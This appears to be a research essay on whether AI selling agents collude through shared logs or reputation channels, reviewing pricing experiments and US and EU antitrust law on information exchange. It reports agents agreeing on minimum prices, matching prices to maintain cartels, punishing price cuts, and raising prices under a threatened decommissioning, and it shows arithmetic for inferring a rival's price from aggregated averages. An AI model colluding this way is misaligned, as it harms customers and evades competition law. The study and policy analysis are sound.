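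Economists have shown that shared reputation can sustain a cartel. *On communication and collusion* (2016), by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, uses Stigler's setting, in which firms cannot see their rivals' prices or sales. Under certain conditions, the firms can collude almost perfectly if they exchange unverifiable messages that cost nothing to send, but they cannot do so without such messages.

Sales reports can expose a cheat even when no one can verify them. Suppose demand for headphones rises and falls for all shops together. While every shop charges $80, one that has had a good week can expect that the others have too, so honest reports tend to agree. A shop that has secretly taken its rivals' customers can no longer tell from its own sales how theirs went, so it doesn't know which lie would match their reports. If the reports keep disagreeing, the shops can infer that someone is cheating.

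Firms are also more likely to be honest when they lose little by it. David Spector's earlier paper, *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports*, shows that firms can use sales reports to rebalance their market shares after an unexpected swing, so that they rely less on price wars. This can help a cartel even when all the private information becomes public after a delay. Spector's *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (2020) also concludes that self-reported sales data may make collusion easier even if nobody can verify them.

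These results concern firms' reports of their own sales. They weaken the objection that a cartel cannot use unverified reports, but they do not show that rivals would accuse one another truthfully. Unlike industry totals, though, an accusation names a specific firm. Awaya and Krishna (2020) explain in *Information exchange in cartels* that antitrust authorities accept exchanges of aggregate data because they think collusion is difficult if nobody can identify the price cutter.

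### What selling agents do when they can talk

Several experiments have let AI sellers exchange messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five selling agents and five buying agents, all running on GPT-4.1. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to sellers and $100 to buyers, which made $90 the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, sellers posted asking prices, buyers posted bids, and the program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and in ten others the sellers could not send messages.

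Sellers who exchanged messages kept asking for more than $90 on average, and their asks became more alike over time, while sellers without messages stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds. The higher asks did not clearly raise trade prices or profits. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the sellers' total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without, but the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. The sellers who exchanged messages presumably lost sales by asking for too much.

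The auction is also a weak test of whether a cartel would survive cheating. Each seller could sell only one lot per round and there were as many buyers as sellers, so no seller could gain by undercutting the others, as Cahyono (2026) points out in *Sticky Collusion*. In Cahyono's small trials of the auction with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, all five sellers asked the same price in every round. Sellers whose memory Cahyono had wiped read the public record of trades and matched the price they found there.

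Pressure from a principal affected prices more than the sellers' messages did. Agrawal and colleagues added a note to the sellers' prompt in which a chief executive threatened to decommission any agent that did not keep healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26. An overseer that read the sellers' messages lowered the average to $86.24 without the threat, but only to $96.16 with it.

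Agents have also fixed prices without any pressure of this kind. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which agents sold identical goods under instructions that did not mention collusion or cooperation. In one case, one of three agents tried a higher price, the others followed, and they repeated this to raise prices step by step. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices at the start. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude formed a cartel in a vending-machine simulation after being told to maximise profits at all costs.

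Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a similar experiment. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market's niches.

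Anthropic then stopped the agents from communicating directly, and they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers of identical goods who compete hard also end up at the same price, close to cost, and Anthropic does not give the price levels that would help tell the two apart. Its account shows that agents will readily form an agreement when they can talk, but not how much the agreement cost buyers or whether anyone cheated on it.

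### Collusion without messages

Selling agents often reach high prices just by watching one another. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran repeated pricing games with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. Two impatient sellers priced at the competitive level, while two patient ones ended up 22 per cent above it.

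This price rise shrank when the sellers differed. Prices rose by only 10 per cent when a patient seller was paired with an impatient one, and by 7 per cent when one seller had less access than the other to its competitor's past prices. Keppo and colleagues' model explains the 7 per cent result, because in it a seller that cannot reliably detect a price cut cannot credibly threaten to punish one. That result is the experimental finding most relevant to reputation channels, since a shared log would give the less informed seller the price information it lacked. The experiment did not test whether a log would bring the price back up.

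More sellers also made collusion harder. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. When a language-model agent was paired with a pricing program that learns by trial and error, prices stayed within 2 to 8 per cent of the competitive level. Differences in model size had little effect. A larger and a smaller model together raised prices by 21 per cent, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

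Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed four cheap models, each from a different developer, in eleven combinations and ran each combination 20 times. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods, with a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. They could see one another's past prices but couldn't send messages. In the table, 0 per cent means competitive profit and 100 per cent means monopoly profit.

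| Sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers earned little because they charged so much that customers stopped buying. Their customers were worse off than under a monopoly, even though the sellers hardly ever wrote about cooperating. Judged by profits alone, this market would have looked competitive.

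Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. The average share was 31 per cent across all mixed markets and 40 per cent across single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Markets with one seller of each model were clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, but markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closer to monopoly profits than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers.

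The agents' opening prices are part of the explanation. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Sellers that run on the same model can therefore begin with something like a common understanding without communicating. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, well above the price that would have earned them the most.

Differences between models may explain much of the two studies' apparent disagreement about how fragile collusion is. Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek sellers ended up charging 11 per cent more than the competitive price, and Lee's four DeepSeek sellers 13 per cent more. Lee's four Claude sellers charged 44 per cent more. The markets and model versions differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a conclusion from the DeepSeek results that four sellers are too many to collude would not hold for Claude.

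Prompt wording also affects prices. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated part of an influential GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. One prompt led to significantly higher prices than another, although prices stayed further from the monopoly level than they had with GPT-4. Adding a new seller that behaved randomly had a stronger effect than adding a warning to the prompt, and it pushed results under both prompts below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that collusion weakens when one seller behaves differently from the others.

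### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

Agents may charge too much out of habit or because they misread the market, so high prices do not prove that a cartel exists. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a small model told to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. When the prompt also told it to avoid collusion, its average price rose to 1.90 and its profit fell.

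Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random draws to come. In one copy, they force a seller to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and they compare its rival's behaviour in the two copies. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. Some response is normal even without a cartel. In the game used to test GPT-5.2, a rival that cared only about its current profit would have had a response of 0.37.

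Of the nine untrained pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching them almost exactly (a response of 1.01). It still reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated. Agents might likewise not carry out the threats they write in a shared log.

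Tran and Yu also ran a simulated financial market in which pairs of traders could send one message per period. Traders running on Qwen3-8B proposed acting together about 80 per cent of the time. None of them threatened to punish a partner, and none responded when the program forced a partner to deviate. But these traders earned no more than competitive traders would have, so they had no cartel profits to protect.

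Training can accidentally teach a model to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One rival copied the model's last price, and the other kept undercutting it. After training, they paired each version with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The version trained against the copying rival ignored price cuts, so cheating was profitable. The version trained against the undercutting rival matched price cuts, so a 10 per cent cut lost money. This second result held in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

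Lee's data also show little punishment of undercutting. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period and reduced each rival's to 0.08. But after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their price in response to only 22 per cent of new undercuts, and Claude sellers to 18 per cent. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and earned more. The Gemini sellers' price tables showed this, but they mostly let the undercutting continue.

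Keppo and colleagues would reply that none of this matters to customers, who pay the high price whatever the reason for it. That is a good argument for using prices to measure harm, but it helps less in judging reputation channels, which work by making punishment faster and better aimed. If sellers charge high prices out of habit, removing the channel will not lower them. If sellers are ready to match a price cut as soon as they learn of it, the channel could be what keeps prices high. GPT-5.2 is the only untrained pricing agent in Tran and Yu's tests that clearly fits the second description, and it is no longer among the strongest models. Tran and Yu warn that negotiation, longer memories or explicit coordination devices might enable collusion that their tests did not reveal.

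### The experiment that is missing

There seems to be no published experiment on price collusion in which sellers could share only judgements about past conduct. The message channels described above also let agents propose future prices, so the effect of gossip cannot be separated from that of an ordinary price-fixing agreement. In most of the pricing games, sellers could also see what their rivals had charged in the last round, so they learned of any price cut after one period and a reputation channel could add little.

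The nearest experiment is in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Selling agents running on GPT-4o chose a product's true quality and its advertised quality, and buying agents then gave them a public thumbs up or thumbs down. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them, but did so less when they could attach a warranty backed by a deposit, which they would lose if a buyer proved the advertisement false. However, the ratings came from buyers, and the program set the price for each advertised quality, so the sellers could not have formed a price cartel.

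ALIGN's agents used gossip to punish one another, but no customers stood to lose from their cooperation. Nobody appears to have tested whether selling agents with a shared log would treat a rival's discount as misconduct. They might treat only fraud and late deliveries that way, or they might consider any conduct that lowers their profits unreliable.

A direct test would let four selling agents offer private discounts, so that rivals could not see the prices customers paid. Some groups of sellers would have no communication channel, some would share a log that accepted only reports about past conduct, and some could exchange any messages. Researchers would then force one seller to give a secret discount, as Tran and Yu do with open price cuts, and check whether the seller that lost the sale reported it and how the others responded. They would also need groups with public prices for comparison.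 If the log raised prices only where discounts were private, faster detection would be the likely cause. If it raised prices in both cases, the agents would more likely be using the log to learn which price the others wanted.

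## Which information competitors may share

A log that warns shops about late deliveries can also expose a rival's discounts, so lawyers have to judge it message by message. Suppose that Shop B's agent posts one of these messages about Shop D:

1. "Delivered late twice in March."
2. "Sold 8 per cent below list yesterday."
3. "Sold 8 per cent below list yesterday. Sellers who do this hurt us all."

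Reputation channels exist for messages like the first. The second tells the other shops that Shop D sold $80 headphones for $73.60, and the third adds an opinion about that sale. A lawyer deciding which of these messages competitors may share would look at each message's subject, age and level of detail, how often such messages arrive, who else can read them, and what kind of market the shops are in. Courts and competition authorities developed these tests for people who shared information through paper reports and telephone calls, and some of the tests work less well for agents that change prices within minutes.

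### American law since 1921

The US Supreme Court has never banned every exchange of information between competitors. In American Column (1921), hardwood producers sent their trade association detailed reports of sales, stocks and prices. The association's manager of statistics circulated the figures with comments urging members not to overproduce, and the Court found the scheme unlawful. In Maple Flooring (1925), the Court allowed another association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales. The summaries did not name buyers, and trade journals published them for buyers to read. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp cites both cases in explaining that such exchanges can be unlawful but often are not.

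The Container case of 1969 was closer to the entry about Shop D. Makers of cardboard boxes would ask a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the rival usually answered because it expected the same favour in return. Although they had not agreed on what to charge, the Court found the practice unlawful because it tended to keep prices stable among a few large sellers of an almost identical product.

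In Gypsum (1978), plasterboard makers argued that they had phoned rivals only to check customers' claims about lower offers. Shop B's agent would have the same reason to ask Shop D's agent about a $68 offer that a shopper claims to have. The Court refused to exempt such calls, but it said that exchanging prices is not illegal per se and that judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

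A federal appeals court gave a fuller list of factors in Todd v. Exxon in 2001, when it let an oil company employee sue 14 companies that had shared salary data. The court considered the structure of the market, how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them.

In the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave health care providers a simpler rule. Under the 1996 version, the agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and no provider accounted for more than 25 per cent of any figure. According to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces Withdrawal of Information Sharing Safety Zone*, firms in many other industries also used this "safety zone" to guide their own data sharing.

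The Justice Department withdrew the policy on 3 February 2023, calling its old statements "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing", according to American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. Doha Mekki, who announced the change, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make even old data commercially valuable. The FTC has since withdrawn the policy too (DLA Piper, 2026).

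Nothing has replaced the safety zone. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, and the Justice Department listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the possible topics. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's questions wanted safe harbours back, and one complained that the law had become "murkier" since the withdrawal. No draft seems to have appeared by early December.

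In a 2024 filing in a case about pork, the Justice Department argued that information sharing alone can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, without proof of an agreement to fix prices, even if the data are aggregated. In February 2026, in a case against four producers of frozen potato products, it argued that an exchange is not presumed lawful even if the data are aggregated, anonymous and about the past, as the law firm McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest* explains. Buyers allege that the four producers control 98 per cent of the market, according to Agri-Pulse's *DOJ weighs in on frozen potato antitrust lawsuit*. The department's filings do not bind a court, and they leave judges to weigh the harm under the rule of reason.

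The Justice Department had accused Agri Stats, a data company, of helping competing meat processors exchange information on prices, output and costs. Agri Stats replied that nobody had shown a market-wide rise in prices and that its reports did not disclose actual prices. The parties settled in May 2026, just before what would have been the first federal enforcement trial in decades to focus on information exchange, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). A trial might have produced a clearer rule. The proposed settlement would stop Agri Stats from ranking companies or marking them with "flags" that could reveal a rival's performance. A reputation score on a selling agent can reveal similar information about a competing seller.

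Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, told companies using pricing tools that they should "know what data go in, where the outputs go". A shop owner whose agent reads and writes to a shared log would have to read the log to follow that advice.

### The European test

The EU's leading case is Banco BPN, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2024. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks €225 million for sharing their lending volumes and credit spreads (the margins banks add to a benchmark interest rate) with one another. It did not accuse them of agreeing on prices. A Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice for guidance, and the Court ruled that exchanging confidential, strategic information can by itself be a restriction by object. The OECD summarises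 the test as whether the exchange, given its content and context, can remove uncertainty about competitors' future conduct.

In a note to the OECD, the EU says that in a normal market each firm decides its own policy and cannot be sure of the timing, extent and details of its rivals' next changes. Strategic information is anything the participants do not already know that is likely to reduce their uncertainty about one another's future conduct, whether on price or anything else they compete on. There is no closed list of forbidden subjects. The EU adds that nobody can specify in general how little detail information must contain to be safe to share.

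The test suits new technology because it does not depend on how the information travels. Its drawback is that a shop owner cannot look up whether a message is allowed. An authority must examine the content, aims and context of an exchange before calling it a restriction by object, but it need not show that prices rose.

Two countries have added information exchange to their competition laws. South Korea did so in 2020, after its Supreme Court ruled in a case about instant noodles that exchanging information was not enough to prove a cartel. The Korean authority first used the new provision against four banks that had shared confidential loan-to-value data, and the banks have appealed. Mexico added information sharing to its cartel provisions in 2025. The OECD reported in May 2026 that the Mexican authority had not yet applied the change.

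### Subject matter

Rivals can coordinate only on things they control, so the most sensitive messages are about prices, output, capacity, costs and plans. The OECD considers operational information, such as logistics or safety information, generally less risky. In its note to the OECD, the EU lists exchanges that the Court of Justice or the European Commission has treated as restrictions by object. Besides future prices, these cover current prices, production capacity, sales forecasts and the characteristics of future products.

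List prices can be sensitive even when customers negotiate a lower price. Joseph Harrington and Lixin Ye showed in 2019 that firms can collude by coordinating list prices or surcharges, because these affect what buyers end up paying. A message that describes a sale as "8 per cent below list" also reminds every reader of the list price.

Harrington also showed, in 2022, that a private exchange of prices can raise what consumers pay under certain conditions, even if nobody monitors or punishes discounts. This result matters more for agents, because most of those that Tran and Yu tested did not punish price cuts. If Harrington's conditions hold, such agents could still raise what consumers pay by telling one another their prices.

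This test also applies to agents, because the danger of sharing information depends on what sellers compete on, not on who writes the message. Agents do make the test harder to apply, since they can combine many individually harmless facts. If Shop D has delivered late three times this week, a rival's agent might infer from this that Shop D's capacity is limited by a shortage of stock, and raise the rival's price. A lawyer should therefore ask what readers could infer from a message as well as what it contains.

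### Age

Old information is usually less dangerous because it is little help in predicting what a rival will do next, and because a cartel that learns of a discount late has trouble deterring it. Authorities used to set fixed limits. The American limit was three months, and the EU's 2010 guidelines presumed that individual data more than a year old were historic. The EU and the UK dropped fixed periods in 2023. In its note to the OECD, the EU gives the example that data may count as historical if their age is several times the average length of the industry's pricing cycles or contracts.

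For agents, a limit based on the pricing cycle could be far too short. If the headphone shops' agents reprice every ten minutes, yesterday's discount is 144 pricing cycles old, and a literal reading of the EU's example would make it historical. But the other shops could still use it to punish Shop D. The EU's approach partly addresses this, because it also considers the age of the information firms normally rely on for decisions. An agent with a permanent log may rely on entries from last year, so even those might not count as historical.

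A three-month limit would not be reliably safe either. In the earlier example of headphones that the manufacturer might discontinue in any week, two shops could keep up a cartel if they learned of a discount within 13 weeks (three months).

Agents can also use old data to predict rivals' prices. If Shop D has discounted in the last week of each of the past six months, its rivals' agents can expect another discount at the end of this month. The proposed settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, would bar the company from training its models on non-public data less than 12 months old. That limit suits leases of about a year, but there is no obvious equivalent for products such as headphones.

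The age test therefore needs a new threshold for agents, based on how long a report stays useful for predicting or punishing a rival. That time depends on how long the agents remember, how regular the rival's behaviour is and how long a cartel can wait before it punishes a discount. It may be much longer than the time between price changes.

### Aggregation

A firm that sees only an industry total or average should not be able to tell what any one rival did. The safety zone's minimum of five contributors and its 25 per cent limit were meant to ensure this. Many authorities still recommend aggregation as a safeguard.

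Agents can defeat such limits with simple arithmetic. Suppose a fifth shop joins the other four, and a service publishes their average price every day, giving each shop equal weight. With five contributors at 20 per cent each, the service meets both numerical limits. On Monday the average is $77.60. On Tuesday a new shop that openly charges $80 replaces Shop D in the survey, the other four shops keep their prices, and the average rises to $80. The survey still meets both limits. Monday's prices add up to 5 × $77.60 = $388, and Tuesday's to 5 × $80 = $400. Subtracting the new shop's $80 from Tuesday's total leaves $320 for the four remaining shops, so Shop D charged $388 − $320 = $68 on Monday.

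A person could do this sum, but an agent can repeat it every day for thousands of products, which few people would do. The safety zone also required that readers be unable to identify any provider's prices, and this survey would not meet that requirement. The three-month delay would have made the answer less useful, but daily publication removes that protection.

Colluding shops may not need to know who gave a discount to punish it. In the 2020 paper mentioned earlier, Awaya and Krishna modelled firms that can cut prices secretly and found that total sales figures can be enough to support almost perfect collusion. Suppose four shops normally sell 100 pairs of headphones a week each. In a slow week they might all sell 80, for a total of 320. But if one shop secretly discounts, it might sell 200 pairs while the others sell 70 each, for a total of 410. Each honest shop can see that its share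 has fallen from 25 to 17 per cent, so it knows that someone has undercut it. If all the honest shops then lower their prices, they punish the discounter.

Fixed numerical limits therefore do not work for agents. It still makes sense to ask, as the OECD does, whether the data permit sufficiently precise inferences about rivals' conduct. An authority could test this by giving an agent the data and seeing how much of that conduct it can infer.

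Average ratings need special care because they are not aggregated across sellers. A score based on 200 reviews hides the reviewers but still identifies the seller. Ratings for late deliveries are meant to do this, but if the reviews concern discounts, every rival can learn from the average which shop is cutting its prices.

### Frequency

Regular exchanges let firms notice a rival's price cut before the rival has profited from it, while an occasional survey shows them the market at only one moment. How often is too often depends on the market. The EU says in its note to the OECD that a quarterly exchange might be infrequent where shops change prices several times a day but frequent where firms change them only a few times a year. It adds that even a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice.

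Norway's three large grocery groups, Coop, NorgesGruppen and Rema, exchanged prices almost continuously. Together they had about 95 per cent of the country's grocery turnover, and they had agreed to let one another's "price hunters" scan prices in their stores. The hunters collected and shared large numbers of prices several times a day. The groups argued that the prices were current, not future, and that any shopper could see them. Norway's competition authority replied that a chain had less reason to start a price cut when its rivals could match it within hours. Raising a price also became less risky, because rivals would notice and could follow. In 2024 the authority fined the groups 4.9 billion kroner, about €420 million, and an appeals tribunal later upheld the decision in full.

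The authority is concerned because a store gains less from cutting its price when rivals match the cut sooner. If the cut earns the store an extra $100 a day until rivals match it, the store gains $700 when they take a week but only about $12 when they take three hours. If the cut costs $50 to advertise, it would not be worth making in the three-hour case.

Some evidence suggests that software has the same effect. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), summarised by the OECD, found that pricing algorithms raised margins only in local markets where more than one competing station had adopted them. This fits the idea that competition weakens when rivals can all react quickly.

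A shared log has no publication schedule because an agent can post whenever something happens, so the number of exchanges per month would be a poor measure of the risk of collusion. A hundred messages about two-year-old sales might have no effect, while one message a year could be enough to stop Shop D from discounting if it arrived within minutes of the sale. For agents, the threshold should depend on how quickly rivals learn of a price change compared with how quickly customers respond to it.

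### Public access

Information that customers can also see is usually less sensitive, because competitors gain no private advantage from it and customers can use it to find a better deal. However, it does not count as readily available if collecting it costs enough to put people off.

The Danish concrete case is the main warning against relying on this test. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent after individual firms' prices became public, though nobody alleged an explicit cartel. In a 1997 paper, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase, and concluded that the published prices had probably made the firms compete less intensely. A plausible reason is that a concrete maker could no longer give one builder a discount without every rival seeing it.

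Norway's grocery prices were public too, in that they were on the shelves, but a shopper would have had to visit many stores to learn what the price hunters knew. Automation has since made posted prices almost free to monitor, so the OECD thinks public information may now be nearly as significant as information that firms share directly. Sharing a posted price among agents that already monitor it may add little, because the monitoring may already cause the harm.

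The OECD suggests that AI agents may help consumers negotiate individually, which would make it harder for sellers to see one another's offers. A log that collected these private discounts would undo this benefit for customers.

A public blockchain registry that anyone can read would hardly satisfy this test if only sellers' agents read it. Customers may also use agents to read it, so the useful question is whether they can act on the information as quickly as rivals can. Even if they can, that is not enough on its own, as the Danish builders found.

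Cutting off only one seller's access to shared price information may not help customers. Byrne and colleagues (2025) studied an Australian petrol retailer that lost access to a price-sharing platform while its rivals kept theirs, and found that margins rose. They argue that losing this information effectively committed the retailer to higher prices.

### Market structure

The same message does more harm among four sellers than among four hundred, because collusion is easier when there are few sellers. It is also easier when their products are alike, demand is stable and newcomers face high barriers. The headphone shops meet two of these conditions, since there are only four of them and they all sell the same model. The EU tells the OECD that an information exchange may have neutral or even positive effects on competition in a market with many small sellers.

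Most of this carries over to agents, and the experiments in the previous section support it. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell towards the competitive level as they added sellers. But the safe number of sellers is uncertain, because Lee's four Claude agents raised prices much more than his four DeepSeek agents. An authority would also need to know which models the sellers use. Ten shops that rely on one model might start with a closer common understanding than four shops that use different ones.

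Sources disagree about whether an information exchange is more concerning in an opaque market or a transparent one. The OECD considers opaque markets riskier because an exchange adds the most transparency there. The EU writes in its note to the OECD that concern grows the more transparent a market already is, although it also says that an exchange that adds little transparency is less likely to have restrictive effects. The headphone market suggests a way to reconcile these views. List prices are public, but discounts are private. A log that reveals the discounts would add a lot of transparency because it would remove the shops' main remaining uncertainty, even though most of the market was already transparent.

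A court may reject a case against an exchange that looks dangerous on most of these tests. In Spain, the dominant tobacco wholesaler, Logista, gave cigarette makers daily sales figures for each product and province. The data were recent, detailed and not public. Spain's competition authority found an infringement in 2019, but the National High Court annulled the €21.9 million fine in 2025 because the authority had not proved the effects. According to the OECD, the court wanted to know how the market would have developed without the exchange. The court noted that the alleged effects appeared only from 2008, although the exchange had begun in the late 1990s, and that some of them appeared even where access to the data had stopped. It also considered the figures useful mainly for logistics.

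The Spanish ruling does not make it safe for competitors to share daily sales figures, since another court might find the figures more revealing and an authority might bring better evidence. But it shows how hard it can be to prove that sharing information harmed competition. Investigators could find this easier with agents, because they could compare each shop's prices just before and just after an entry in the log. They would still struggle if the shops had used the log from the start and nobody knew what prices would have been without it.

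### Late deliveries, discounts and disapproval

The first message, "delivered late twice in March", should normally be lawful. It describes past service, shops that swap stock with Shop D have a good reason to want it, and customers would benefit too. In its note to the OECD, the EU gives a similar example of useful sharing, in which online marketplaces tell one another about sellers of counterfeit goods. The message would become more sensitive if it were about this week and showed that Shop D had run out of stock. It would also be a problem if Shop B had made it up.

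"Sold 8 per cent below list yesterday" is much riskier. It names a seller, gives a price that rivals could not see and is only a day old. In the United States, a court would compare it with the prices that box makers gave one another in Container and weigh its effects under the rule of reason. In the EU, an authority might treat regular exchanges of such messages as a restriction by object, because EU cases have done so for current prices. It might also prove the effects, as Norway's authority did. The case would be weaker if Shop D had advertised the discount to everyone.

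Gossip differs from most exchanges in these cases because the sender reports on someone else. The Portuguese banks told one another about their own loans, whereas Shop B passes on what a customer told it about Shop D. The EU's rule seems broad enough to cover this, since it prohibits contacts that influence a competitor's conduct as well as contacts that reveal a firm's own plans. The Norwegian groups also collected information about one another. But Shop D would be unusual in belonging to the log that carried the information that harmed it.

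The third message adds only a comment, but that comment may matter more than the price. In its note to the OECD, the EU says that sharing even readily available facts can reduce uncertainty further if participants attach comments that signal what they want competitors to do. The fact that Shop D's discount was already public would therefore not be a complete defence. The EU adds that public statements signalling how competitors should or should not act can be restrictions by object. The other shops can detect a discount from the price alone, but from the comment they also learn that Shop B wants discounts to stop, which helps them reach a common understanding. The comments in American Column had a similar role, since the statistician told hardwood producers what to conclude from the figures.

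This rule matters for reputation channels because they are built to carry comments. In ALIGN, the recipient's agent must choose a tone for every report, and four of the five tones express approval or disapproval. If Shop B's agent reports the discount as a "complaint" or "criticism", it turns the second message into the third. "Praising" a shop that kept to the list price would send the same signal, as would a score of two out of ten with the tag "sold below list price".

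Neutral wording helps only if the channel is also neutral. The headphone shops created their log to record counterparties who caused trouble, so an entry about a discount marks the discount as trouble even if the agent adds no comment. A plain list of yesterday's sales would not imply this, but it would still reveal the price.

An agent's disapproval is suspicious when it targets something that benefits customers, such as a discount, a longer guarantee or a free return. Criticism of a late delivery is not suspicious in itself, because customers also want sellers to deliver on time. An authority therefore has to consider both the tone of a message and its subject.

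No court appears to have decided how to treat tones or scores that software assigns. An agent's training may lead it to choose "criticism" for any deviation from a stated price, even if its owner never wanted to influence anyone. The message may be dangerous whether or not the shops coordinated in the legal sense. The verdicts below assume that someone can prove the coordination.

| Test | "Delivered late twice in March" | "Sold 8 per cent below list yesterday" | The same, with disapproval | Does the test work for agents? |
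|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Service, usually safe | Price, sensitive | Price, and how rivals should compete | Yes, if readers' inferences count |
| Age | Past, unless it reveals a current shortage | One day old, still useful to a cartel | One day old, and the comment may guide future conduct | Needs a new threshold, based on how long a report stays useful |
| Aggregation | Names the seller, as a warning must | Names the discounter | Names the discounter and blames it | Fixed numbers fail, so test what agents can infer |
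| Frequency | Matters little | Worse the sooner rivals learn | Worse the sooner rivals learn | Needs a new threshold, based on delay |
| Public access | Better if buyers can read it | Less risky if already advertised | Risky even if already advertised | Not enough alone, even if buyers can act as fast as rivals |
| Market structure | Matters little | Dangerous among four similar shops | Dangerous among four similar shops | Mostly, but the safe number of sellers is unknown |
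| Likely verdict in the EU | Lawful | Probably unlawful if private and regular | Probably a restriction by object | Depends on context |
| Likely verdict in the US | Lawful | Rule of reason, with Container as a guide | Rule of reason, and possible evidence of price fixing | Depends on context |

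## When an exchange between agents counts as an agreement, and who answers for it

The owners of the headphone shops may never learn that their agents have been reporting Shop D's discounts to one another. A court would have to decide whether the agents' messages amount to coordination between the shops, and whether the shops are liable for what their agents wrote and read.

### Agreement, concerted practice and parallel conduct

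Firms make an agreement when they share an intention to act in a certain way, however informally they express it. If Shop B's agent wrote "let's all stay at $80" and the other agents accepted, the messages would be clear evidence of an agreement.

Parallel conduct is lawful in itself. The EU's note to the OECD confirms that firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to their competitors' actual or likely conduct. MLex (2026), reporting on a conference in Washington, gives the usual American example of two petrol stations that raise their prices together because each watches the other's sign. Four selling agents that settle on $80 by reading one another's public prices are in much the same position.

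A concerted practice lies between an agreement and independent conduct, and it doesn't require anyone to promise anything. In 1972 the Court of Justice described it as coordination between firms that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". An authority must show contact between competitors, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between them. It does not have to decide whether the result is an agreement or a concerted practice, as long as it proves at least the latter.

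Gossip about prices fits this middle category best. The entry about Shop D is a contact, and the shops' later prices are conduct. With only matching prices and no log, the authority would have to show that coordination was the only plausible explanation, which is difficult when four shops sell the same headphones.

The Sherman Act has no category between agreement and independent action, so an American plaintiff must prove an agreement, although a court can infer one from circumstantial evidence. Hovenkamp explains that courts often treat an information exchange as a "plus factor", which can support other evidence of price fixing. The same logged exchange could therefore infringe EU law but be only one piece of evidence in an American price-fixing case.

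### The presumption that a firm uses what it receives

An authority can rarely prove what a manager was thinking when she set a price. EU law therefore presumes that if a firm receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market, it takes that information into account. The rule that one meeting can be enough comes from T-Mobile Netherlands (2009), in which five Dutch mobile operators had met once and discussed cutting the commission they paid to dealers. The disclosure can also be one-way, so Shop C's agent could implicate its owner just by reading the log.

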